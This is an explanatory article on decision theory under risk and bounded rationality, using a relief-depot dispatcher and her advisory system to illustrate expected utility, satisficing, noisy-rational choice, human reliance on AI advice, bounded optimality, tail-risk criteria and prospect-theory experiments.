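# Rational choice under risk by people and machines, and how bounded rationality affects their joint decisions

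## What rational choice under risk and bounded rationality mean

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose among options and how they ought to choose. Much of it concerns choice under risk, where the chooser does not know what will happen but knows or can estimate how likely each outcome is. A doctor weighing an operation faces risk, as does a judge setting bail or a driver pulling out to overtake. The standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave its modern form in 1944. In 1955 the political scientist Herbert Simon objected that real people lack both the knowledge and the computing skill to follow it. His objection led to research on bounded rationality, which is choice by agents with limited information, time, attention and computing power.

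Doctors, judges and drivers now often choose with advice from a machine, so both bodies of work have to cover pairs of choosers as well as individuals. A small invented case illustrates most of the ideas. Each morning a dispatcher at a relief depot sends food to a village by one of two roads. On the long road, a light truck delivers 4 crates for certain. On the river road, a heavy truck carries 10 crates, but on half of all mornings the river floods the road and nothing arrives. An advisory system, a program that reads weather and traffic data, recommends a road, and the dispatcher decides which one to use.

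### Risk, deeper uncertainty and two kinds of theory

The dispatcher's problem is one of risk because the flood records give her a probability. Without those records, or with a depot in an unsurveyed valley, she would face a deeper uncertainty, in which any number she wrote down would be close to a guess. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, but its border is blurred in practice, and the probabilities in most real decisions are less clear than those in roulette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. Even with comprehensive weather statistics, she has to judge how far to trust the data collection and whether the figures apply to the day in question.

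Expected utility theory can still handle such cases by using a person's own degrees of belief in place of known odds. The arithmetic stays the same, but the result is only as good as the beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among bets are orderly enough, they reveal a set of probabilities. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely.

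A normative theory of choice sets the standard for a rational choice, while a descriptive theory predicts what people will in fact choose. A descriptive theory is wrong if people depart from it, but people who depart from a normative theory may themselves be mistaken, just as a child's wrong sum is no evidence against arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* also uses arithmetic to distinguish a third kind, prescriptive theory, which is advice fitted to a particular chooser. Peano's axioms define correct addition, for example, but teachers don't use them to teach seven-year-olds to add.

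### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how much the decision-maker values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the utility function. The rational choice is the option with the highest total.

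Suppose that the first crates to reach the village feed the hungriest people and that each further crate matters a little less. The square root also rises by less with each crate, so let the dispatcher's utility be the square root of the number of crates delivered. Her expected utility is √4 = 2 for the long road and ½ × √10 + ½ × √0 ≈ 1.58 for the river road. She should take the long road, even though the river road delivers more crates on average (5 against 4).

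The river road is worth exactly as much to her as a sure delivery of 2.5 crates, which also has a utility of 1.58 (1.58² = 2.5). This sure amount is called the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Because it is below the gamble's average of 5 crates, she is risk-averse. An agent whose certainty equivalent equals the average is risk-neutral, and one whose certainty equivalent is above the average is risk-seeking.

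Suppose that the advisory system was programmed to maximise the expected number of crates. It is then risk-neutral, and it recommends the river road. The dispatcher and the system use the same facts about trucks and floods, and neither makes an arithmetic mistake, but they reach different choices. The system recommends the river road whenever the chance of getting through is above 40%, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. The dispatcher needs a chance above 63%, since 0.63 × √10 is about 2. Between those two figures, a person who looked only at the crate count would score her refusal as an error.

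Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey before them, proposed using the same sort of break-even point to measure utility. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between. This person compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until the two seem equally good. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up the scale: 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Comparing the utilities of two people, or of a person and a machine, therefore can't show which of them cares more about an outcome.

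### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason for a rational agent to multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results, rather than, say, guard against the worst case. They derived this formula from four axioms, which are conditions on preferences among gambles.

1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. The dispatcher can compare any two roads on her map.
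2. Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. If the hill road is no worse than the river road for her, and the long road no worse than the hill road, then the long road is no worse than the river road.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain.
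4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when each becomes one branch of a gamble whose other branch is the same. If the dispatcher prefers the long road, she should still prefer it on a morning when either truck has the same one-in-ten chance of not starting.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the agent always ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The theorem concerns the pattern of the agent's choices, not the thinking behind them, so the agent need not calculate anything. Simon later criticized the omission of the thinking process.

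Each axiom has critics. Completeness seems reasonable for investment portfolios, but much less so for a choice between teaching two more people to read and letting two more people live to sixty. Some philosophers challenge transitivity with the example of a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and so may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

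Independence is the most disputed axiom because of a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 option. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Yet most people do not think it foolish to avoid the risk of getting nothing when a good prize is certain, and decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their choices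 or the axiom should be abandoned. The axiom does fail as a description of behaviour, and its best-known replacement is prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and weight probabilities unevenly.

### How a cycle of preferences costs money

One argument for transitivity, which does not rely on intuition, is that someone with cyclic preferences can lose money through trades they want to make. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in a dean's office in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500 and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but also prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. The academic starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for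 C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic wanted every trade but ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the same trades could then be repeated.

Gustafsson grants that someone who knows the three offers in advance can reason backward from the last, take C and refuse to go further. But he shows that the dean can rearrange the offers so that even an academic with this foresight loses money. Suppose the dean announces that the academic may first pay $20 to keep A and end the offers. An academic who refuses may swap A for B, and one who refuses that too may swap A for C. At the last step the academic would take C. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A less $20. If the preference for A over B is worth more than $20, the academic pays, even though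 refusing all three offers would have secured the same contract for free.

The argument does not depend on how likely people are to meet such a dean, which few ever will. It tests for a flaw in the preferences themselves, which is that someone who acts on them ends up with an outcome that is worse by their own standards. Gustafsson finds that arguments of this type also support completeness and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

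### Simon's objection and satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized a different part of the theory, its assumptions about what an agent must know and compute to follow it. The agent must assign a definite value to every possible outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and rank all those values consistently. It must also know which outcome each option will bring, or at least the probabilities. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this in situations of any complexity. He admitted that his own evidence for what they do instead was thin. He called it casual empiricism and drew on common experience because psychology had little else to offer at the time.

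Chess gave Simon a firmer example. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, and no player looks at them all. Simon tried a simpler procedure on two positions. He looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if one of them spoiled it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. Savage, a champion of expected utility, later raised a related difficulty about his own theory. To comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

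Simon replaced maximising with a procedure now known as satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, the least that counts as good enough, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it, without checking whether a later option is better. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a search usually finds something eventually.

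Suppose the dispatcher will accept any road that is sure to deliver at least 4 crates. She considers the river road first and rejects it because it might deliver nothing. The long road meets her requirement, so she chooses it and stops looking. She has made the same choice as the expected-utility calculation without using probabilities. But by stopping there, she would miss a third road further down her list even if it were certain to deliver 6 crates.

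Simon's own example was a person selling a house, who regards $15,000 as acceptable and hears offers one by one. This seller can be compared directly with the ideal, because Simon worked out in an appendix the best acceptance price for each day. It equals the average price the seller can expect by refusing today and choosing optimally from then on. Suppose that each day brings one offer, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and that the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should refuse anything lower. The seller can then expect an average of $16,250 from the last two days, so that is the best acceptance price on the day before those, and so on for earlier days. These calculations are easy for a seller who knows the distribution of offers for every remaining day, but hardly any seller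 does. Simon's seller instead starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) note in *Simon's bounded rationality* that the phrase "bounded rationality" does not occur in Simon's 1955 paper and first appears in his writing in 1957. By then there were already two competing interpretations of the idea, and both persist. Many economists treat thinking and searching as costs like any other, so that once these are included in the problem, the satisficer is maximising. Simon had anticipated this argument. He wrote that if the seller knew what further search would cost and bring, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but a real chooser generally does not know these costs and so needs simpler rules. In his early work, he did not give up expected utility as the ideal, but claimed that it gives little guidance to agents who cannot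 reach it. Later theories such as bounded optimality try to provide that guidance.

### Noisy-rational choice

Satisficing is an account of a procedure. Engineers who want a machine to predict people, or to learn what they want from what they choose, mostly work with something cruder: people tend to pick the better option, but not always. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critical review of how AI research models human values, gives the usual formula, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in physics:

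P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the utility of a risky option is its expected utility. Each option's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows toward infinity the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

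If two options have utilities 5 and 4, a person chooses the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Only the difference in utility matters, so utilities of 105 and 104 give the same percentages. Mistakes are more frequent when the utilities are closer. With her utilities of 2 and 1.58, the dispatcher would take the long road on 60% of mornings at β = 1 and on 78% at β = 3. A value of β is meaningful as a measure of rationality only once the scale of utility is fixed, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β.

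The formula also satisfies the psychologist Duncan Luce's condition that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. At β = 1, a third option with a utility of 3 would take 9% of the choices, and the better of the original two would still be chosen 2.7 times as often as the other.

This remains the standard model of human choice in machine learning. Developers who train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better normally fix one β for all the judgements, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying β with how reliable each judgement is likely to be. This helps with differences in reliability, but a larger weakness remains. The formula treats errors as random and rarer as the stakes grow, whereas many human errors are systematic. Someone who consistently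 overweights small probabilities will err in the same direction every time, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that no amount of added noise can represent such a bias.

### The dispatcher and the advisory system

When the dispatcher and the system decide together, reliance is the extent to which she follows its advice or leaves the decision to it. Reliance is behavior, while trust is a feeling, so she may distrust the system and follow it anyway because trucks are waiting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on machines at the right moments. In 20 of them, participants could answer before seeing the advice and again afterward. Without the first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether a participant followed the advice or already agreed with it.

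She over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects right advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts two cases in her favour, one where she was wrong and switched to the system's right answer, and one where she was right and kept her answer despite the system's wrong advice. These definitions come from tasks with known correct answers, and they fit choice under risk less well. If the system recommends the river road at a 90% chance of getting through and the river floods, the delivery fails even though the advice was sound. A fair test of her reliance has to take into account what she and the system could have known that morning.

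Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows that the output is wrong. The dispatcher shows this bias if she sends the heavy truck down the river road on the system's recommendation while the radio on her desk is reporting water over the bridge. Had the radio been silent, she would have been relying on bad advice with no way of knowing it was bad. The idea came out of research on aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong directive, as the dispatcher does when she sends the truck. In an error of omission, the system fails to raise an alarm and the person, who has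 stopped looking, misses the problem too. The European Union's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, uses the term more loosely for a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, and does not mention contrary evidence.

Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. The dispatcher has it if she rejects the system's advice because a machine produced it, even though its record is better than hers. An override is any decision she makes against the recommendation, whatever her reason. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Some overrides come from aversion, some from what she hears on the radio, and some from the difference between valuing crates by their square root and by their number, so a count of overrides does not show how many have each cause.

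The last two terms, augmentation and complementarity, describe results. Augmentation means that the dispatcher does better with the system than she does alone. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either alone, which is harder because they must also beat the system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which calls complementarity "synergy", describes an experiment that produced both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That is a large augmentation, but the AI alone was more accurate. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people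 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, though an experiment with a few tasks cannot establish that.

The right yardstick depends on whether the machine could do the job alone. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, augmentation may be all that matters. Otherwise, a study that never tests the machine by itself cannot show whether the human helped. In later work in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore report the two measures separately and compute the second only from experiments that include such a test. Good reliance is not enough by itself to establish complementarity. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) treats it as a possible stand-in for complementarity and looks for the further conditions under which one guarantees the other. Choosing well between the dispatcher and the system does not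 help when both are wrong about the road.

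## Theories of good decisions for people and machines with limited means

Simon's objection that real people cannot carry out the expected-utility calculation also applies to computers. Suppose the relief depot grows, and the advisory system has to assign three trucks to four roads every morning for a week. There are 4³ = 64 possible assignments each day and 64⁷, or about 4.4 trillion, possible schedules for the week. Even the best fixed schedule would fall short, because Thursday's best assignment depends on which roads flooded on Wednesday.

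### Planning for the highest expected reward

Engineers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. They list the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The system then looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, with the highest expected total reward over T steps:

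E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

This is expected utility with the outcome spread over time. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error, has the same goal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, cite reinforcement learning as a case where expected utility clearly serves as a norm rather than a description of behaviour.

Instead of listing every schedule, a program can start from the last day and work backward, computing the best action once for each state. But thirty yes-or-no facts about bridges, trucks and village stocks make about a billion states, and every further fact doubles the number. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) conclude in *Selecting Computations* that finding an exact solution is intractable for almost all realistic problems of this kind. Most programs instead simulate a limited number of possible futures and take the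 action that looks best, so they need a way to choose which futures to simulate and when to stop.

### Bounded optimality

A perfectly rational agent would maximise expected utility at every instant, but calculation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. AI researchers long settled for programs that eventually produce the answer that would have been right when the calculation began. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that a chess program of this type finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and so would lose on time.

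They propose a standard that a real machine can meet. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the same environments:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l. Because V depends on events in the world, it already includes the effects of a late answer. Some program must meet the standard. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, although Russell and Subramanian could not say which.

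For simpler machines they could find the best program. Their example is a mail sorter that must read an address before the next letter arrives. It has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the result of the best procedure it has finished. If the next letter always comes after 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second procedure and earns 0.7. If the letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and earns 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one earns 0.25, which is the best the machine can do. The best program changes with the environment, even though the hardware and procedures stay the same.

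Russell and Subramanian build a program for cases where the designer doesn't know the deadlines. It runs the best procedure for a 1-second limit, then the best one for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program made for the actual deadlines does on the slower machine, provided that something tells it when to stop. These proofs cover very simple agents, and Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complex ones.

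### What a minute's thought is worth

An agent can decide when to stop computing by treating each computation like any other action and estimating its value. That value is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the time and other resources the computation uses. The agent should stop and act when no further computation has a positive value.

Suppose the advisory system has found a route that costs 10. Another minute's search has a 30% chance of finding one that costs 6, and if the search fails, the truck takes the old route. The expected saving is 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2. If a minute's delay costs 1, the search has a net value of 0.2 and is worth making. If the delay costs 2, the net value is −0.8 and the truck should leave. The search is valuable only because it might change the route, so a minute spent calculating the chosen route's cost to another decimal place is worth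 nothing if no result could lead to a different choice.

Hay and colleagues prove that a planner who looks only one computation ahead may stop too soon but never continues when the best policy would stop. Suppose that finding the better route is worth 4, each minute of delay costs 1, and a search has no chance of finding the route in under two minutes but a 60% chance in two. The first minute alone has a value of −1, but the two together are worth 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4, so a planner who considers only the first minute would not search. Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If a free and infallible adviser would save the depot 2 on average, and a minute costs 1, the best policy searches for no more than two minutes on average. A single search can run much longer when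 the evidence keeps returning to an even balance.

These ideas improved a program for the board game Go. Earlier programs chose which lines of play to simulate by a method from the theory of slot machines. That method limits pulls on bad machines because they lose the gambler money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the method simulated weak-looking moves too rarely. It also had no rule for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues got better play by estimating the value of each simulation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to the reasoning that a language model generates before it answers.

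### Deciding how long to decide

The route example took the 30% as given, but somebody has to estimate such a figure and decide how carefully to estimate it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the choice of computations as a Markov decision process in which the states are beliefs and the actions are computations. Solving that process exactly can be harder than solving the original problem. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that in daily life people do stop moving to higher levels of deciding how to decide, and that the puzzle is what makes it rational to stop.

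Some regresses are harmless, because from some level upward every decision confirms the one below. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, constructs one where this never happens. A firm pays programmers to find a rule that gives the most profitable output for every possible wage. Once their pay counts as a cost, the firm would do better with a cheaper rule that names only the right output for today's wage. But choosing that single output for each possible wage again requires a rule with many answers, so the same argument applies one level up. The result depends on Mongin's assumption that rules with more distinct answers cost more at every level, and he grants that other assumptions change it. Still, it is not always possible to include the cost of thinking and then maximise.

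*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews several replies. Some theorists prove that the levels converge under suitable conditions, but their proofs describe people as facing an endless series of problems. The philosopher Jon Elster suggests stopping at some level and accepting what is good enough, though setting that standard also takes thought. The paper proposes judging each level separately. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick guess would take more effort than it saved, so a sensible policy for when to check will let some wrong guesses through. A rational policy can therefore produce an irrational answer. People can deliberate only about the first few levels, so they do not face the rest.

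Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress differently, by looking for the best program instead of the best deliberation for each decision. The advisory system's program might contain a crude rule, such as "search for one more minute if the loss from delay is below 1.2". The program is bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine does better over its working life. Its designer still has to work out how the machine should reason, but does so once, for thousands of mornings. Crude methods like this also have a practical advantage. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect reasoning about one's own reasoning is often likely to do worse than none, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer, while a modest amount can do better than either.

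### People as bounded-optimal agents

Evolution and learning may have done for people some of what a designer does for a machine. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) and *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) both base a research method on this possibility. The researcher states the problem that a mental process solves and the environment it works in, specifies the operations the mind can perform and the time and effort each one takes, and derives the strategy that uses them best. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

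Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to the first number that came to mind, shows how a bias can follow from this analysis. Suppose a person starts from a figure that is 40 too low. Each round of thought halves the error, but takes effort that is as bad for the person as 6 units of error. The first round removes 20 and the second removes 10, so both are worth the effort. A third would remove only 5, so the person should stop after two, with an answer that is still 10 too low. This error is systematic, unlike the random errors in the noisy-rational model, but stopping there is still the best use the person can make of their mind.

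The method's flexibility is also its main weakness. A researcher who can choose which goals and cognitive limits to assume can make many behaviours look optimal, so the assumed limits need independent evidence. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that people can alter some of their cognitive limits, which would make those limits part of what a person optimises. Some errors also have no obvious connection with scarce resources. For example, when someone lifts two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, although expecting small things to be light should make it feel lighter.

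### Simple rules in the right environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues defend mental shortcuts on other grounds. Their theory of ecological rationality holds that a simple rule is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, and that it may be more accurate than a complicated rule even when thinking takes no effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the role of the environment with birds that pick insects off plants and birds that catch them in flight. Neither method is better everywhere, but picking works better where many insects are on the leaves and few are in the air.

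Some crude rules predict well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted couples' reported happiness by comparing how often they made love with how often they fought. Only 2 of 30 happily married couples fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Gigerenzer's group later compared tallying, which gives every clue the same weight, with linear regression, which fits the weights to past data. With small samples, tallying predicted new cases better.

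A simple rule can predict better than a flexible one because prediction error depends on both bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains when a rule's predictions are averaged over many samples, and variance is how much those predictions scatter from one sample to another. Apart from noise that no rule can remove, the expected squared error is bias² + variance. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, and a flexible one has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. The simple rule has the lower error, 13 against 17. Four times as much data would typically cut each variance to a quarter, and the flexible rule would then have the lower error, 5 against 10.

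Lieder and Griffiths treat a shortcut as the best balance of accuracy and effort, so faster computers should weaken the case for it. In Gigerenzer's small samples, the problem is too little data, which a faster computer would not fix. A Bayesian can reply that a reasoner with sensible prior beliefs would keep the regression weights moderate and get the same benefit, so regression with unrestricted weights was never the ideal. According to the encyclopedia, no simple rule of this kind does well on all the standard data sets, but almost every set has some simple rule that does, so a person has to know which rule suits the case at hand.

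Ecological rationality also gives the axioms a smaller role. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Pothos and Pleskac (2022) distinguish theories based on consistency from theories based on how well people reach their goals, and note a lack of evidence that people's actual inconsistencies harm them. Money pumps prove that inconsistency can lose people money, but not that this happens to many people.

### Criteria for rare disasters

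So far the standard of success has been an average, which can hide a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose the advisory system compares two plans. Plan A always leads to a loss of 10. Plan B leads to a loss of 500 with a probability of 1% and otherwise no loss, so its average loss is 5. A system that minimises average loss picks B.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. The planner might reject any plan with more than a 0.5% chance of costing over 100, then choose the remaining plan with the lowest average cost. This rule excludes B, but a 2% limit would allow it. The constraint also doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds 100, so B would still pass the 2% test if the disaster cost 5 million.

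Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of the disaster. It is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For plan B, that 5% consists of the 1% of cases that cost 500 and another 4% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 500 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 100. For plan A it is 10. The name comes from value at risk, which is the cost that a plan does not exceed in, say, 95% of cases. For plan B the value at risk is 0, because all the disaster cases fall in the other 5%.

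| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 5 | B |
| Value at risk, 95% | 10 | 0 | B |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 10 | 100 | A |
| Average of the worst 1% of cases | 10 | 500 | A |

Planners can compute CVaR without sorting the cases, from a formula that the mathematicians Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[max(cost − z, 0)] / α

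Here α is the share of worst cases, and z is a threshold that the planner varies. For plan B with α = 0.05, the best threshold is 0, which again gives a CVaR of 5 / 0.05 = 100. The planner chooses α. Plan B's CVaR falls to 10 when α reaches 0.5, so any planner who chooses a smaller α will choose plan A.

### Whether such caution is rational

Defenders of expected utility can prefer plan A without a new criterion. They argue that if the disaster kills a driver, 500 understates the harm. At 1,500, plan B's average loss is 15, and the ordinary calculation favors A, as it does for any figure above 1,000. On this view, the utilities should already reflect caution, as they did when the dispatcher valued crates by the square root of their number, and a planner who adds a separate penalty for the worst outcomes may count the same harm twice.

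They can also point out that over 10,000 independent trips, plan A costs 100,000 and plan B about 50,000, give or take 5,000. A depot that applied the 5% criterion to each trip separately would almost certainly pay about twice as much as necessary. The argument is weaker if one flood can destroy every truck at once, or if the first disaster closes the depot.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that utilities do not capture everything a rational person may care about. Two people could value every outcome alike and agree on every probability, yet differ in how much weight they give to the worst that might happen. She represents this weight by a risk function r. For a gamble with two outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

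REU = u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p³, the chance of improving on the worst outcome counts for less, and plan B is worth −500 + 0.99³ × 500 ≈ −14.9. Plan A is worth −10, so this chooser takes A while still scoring the disaster at 500. A milder function such as p² gives B a value of −9.95, which is just enough to keep it ahead.

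Allais's lottery tickets separate the two positions, because a risk function can fit the common pattern of choices and no utility function can. With r(p) = p^1.3 and utility equal to dollars, the sure $2,400 has a value of 2,400, higher than the first gamble's value of about 2,393. In the second pair, the 33 tickets for $2,500 have a value of about 592, higher than the value of about 590 for the 34 tickets for $2,400. An expected-utility theorist can respond that getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply getting nothing, so it should have its own utility. This response keeps the axiom intact, but if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, hardly any choice would violate it.

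### Plans that fall apart halfway

A stronger objection to tail-based criteria is that a planner using them may abandon its own plan. Suppose a truck is about to leave, and the bridge ahead has an 8% chance of being closed. There is no extra cost if the bridge is open, but otherwise the driver must use plan A or plan B.

Before departure, planning to use A carries an 8% chance of a cost of 10. The worst 5% of cases all cost 10, so the CVaR is 10. Planning to use B carries a 0.08% chance of a cost of 500, so the CVaR is 0.0008 × 500 / 0.05 = 8. The system therefore plans to use B. If the bridge is closed when the truck arrives, the same calculation for the rest of the trip gives 10 for A and 100 for B. The system then switches to A, even though its original plan already allowed for the closure.

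The switch can cost money. Suppose plan B requires a non-refundable deposit of 1 before departure. The system pays it, since 9 is less than 10, and then uses A if the bridge is closed. Whether the bridge is open or closed, the depot pays 1 more than if it had planned on A from the start. Buchak's chooser can lose money in the same way. With r(p) = p³, the risk-weighted cost before departure is about 1.2 for B and 2.2 for A, but at the closed bridge it is 14.9 for B and 10 for A. A planner who minimises average cost prefers B at both times.

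To avoid this problem, the planner can bind itself to the original plan, which means using B at the bridge when its own criterion favours A. It can also foresee the switch and refuse to pay the deposit. Or it can apply the criterion stage by stage, working backward from the end, so that the plan already contains the choices it will make later. This last method removes the reversals but can compound the planner's caution. The worst 5% of the worst 5% is one case in 400, so a plan with many stages may guard almost only against the most extreme outcomes.

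### What the theories take for granted

Theory can settle whether a set of preferences is consistent, and which program or plan is best once someone has fixed the goals, probabilities, costs and limits. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, calls such verdicts conditional because they depend on assumptions about what is good for the agent and what limits its abilities. Mathematics cannot establish that a person's mind has the limits in the model, or that this year's rule will suit next year's environment. It also cannot supply the chance of disaster in plan B, which has the lower average cost only if that chance is below 2%. Experience is a poor guide to such a small probability. If the true chance were 3%, plan B would cost 15 on average, but a depot that used it a hundred times would still have about a 5% chance of having no disasters. If the true chance were 1%, the depot would have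 a 37% chance of having no disasters, and its records would then show no costs from plan B.

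## Choice experiments with people

Psychologists and economists study how people choose under risk by offering them gambles with stated odds and recording their choices. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used answers from students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States to build prospect theory. The patterns they reported have replicated well, but researchers still disagree about what causes them and whether they apply to people who learn the odds from experience.

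### A sure 3,000 or a chance of 4,000

Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to imagine a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain (about a month's income for a family at the time) and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble pays 3,200 on average, but 80% of people chose the certain 3,000. They then offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the gamble for 4,000.

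As with Allais's lottery tickets, no utility function fits both majorities. With the utility of nothing again set at zero, the two common choices imply:

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Dividing the lower line by 0.25 gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the upper line. Assuming that people are very cautious doesn't resolve this, because caution changes the utilities and the contradiction holds for any utilities.

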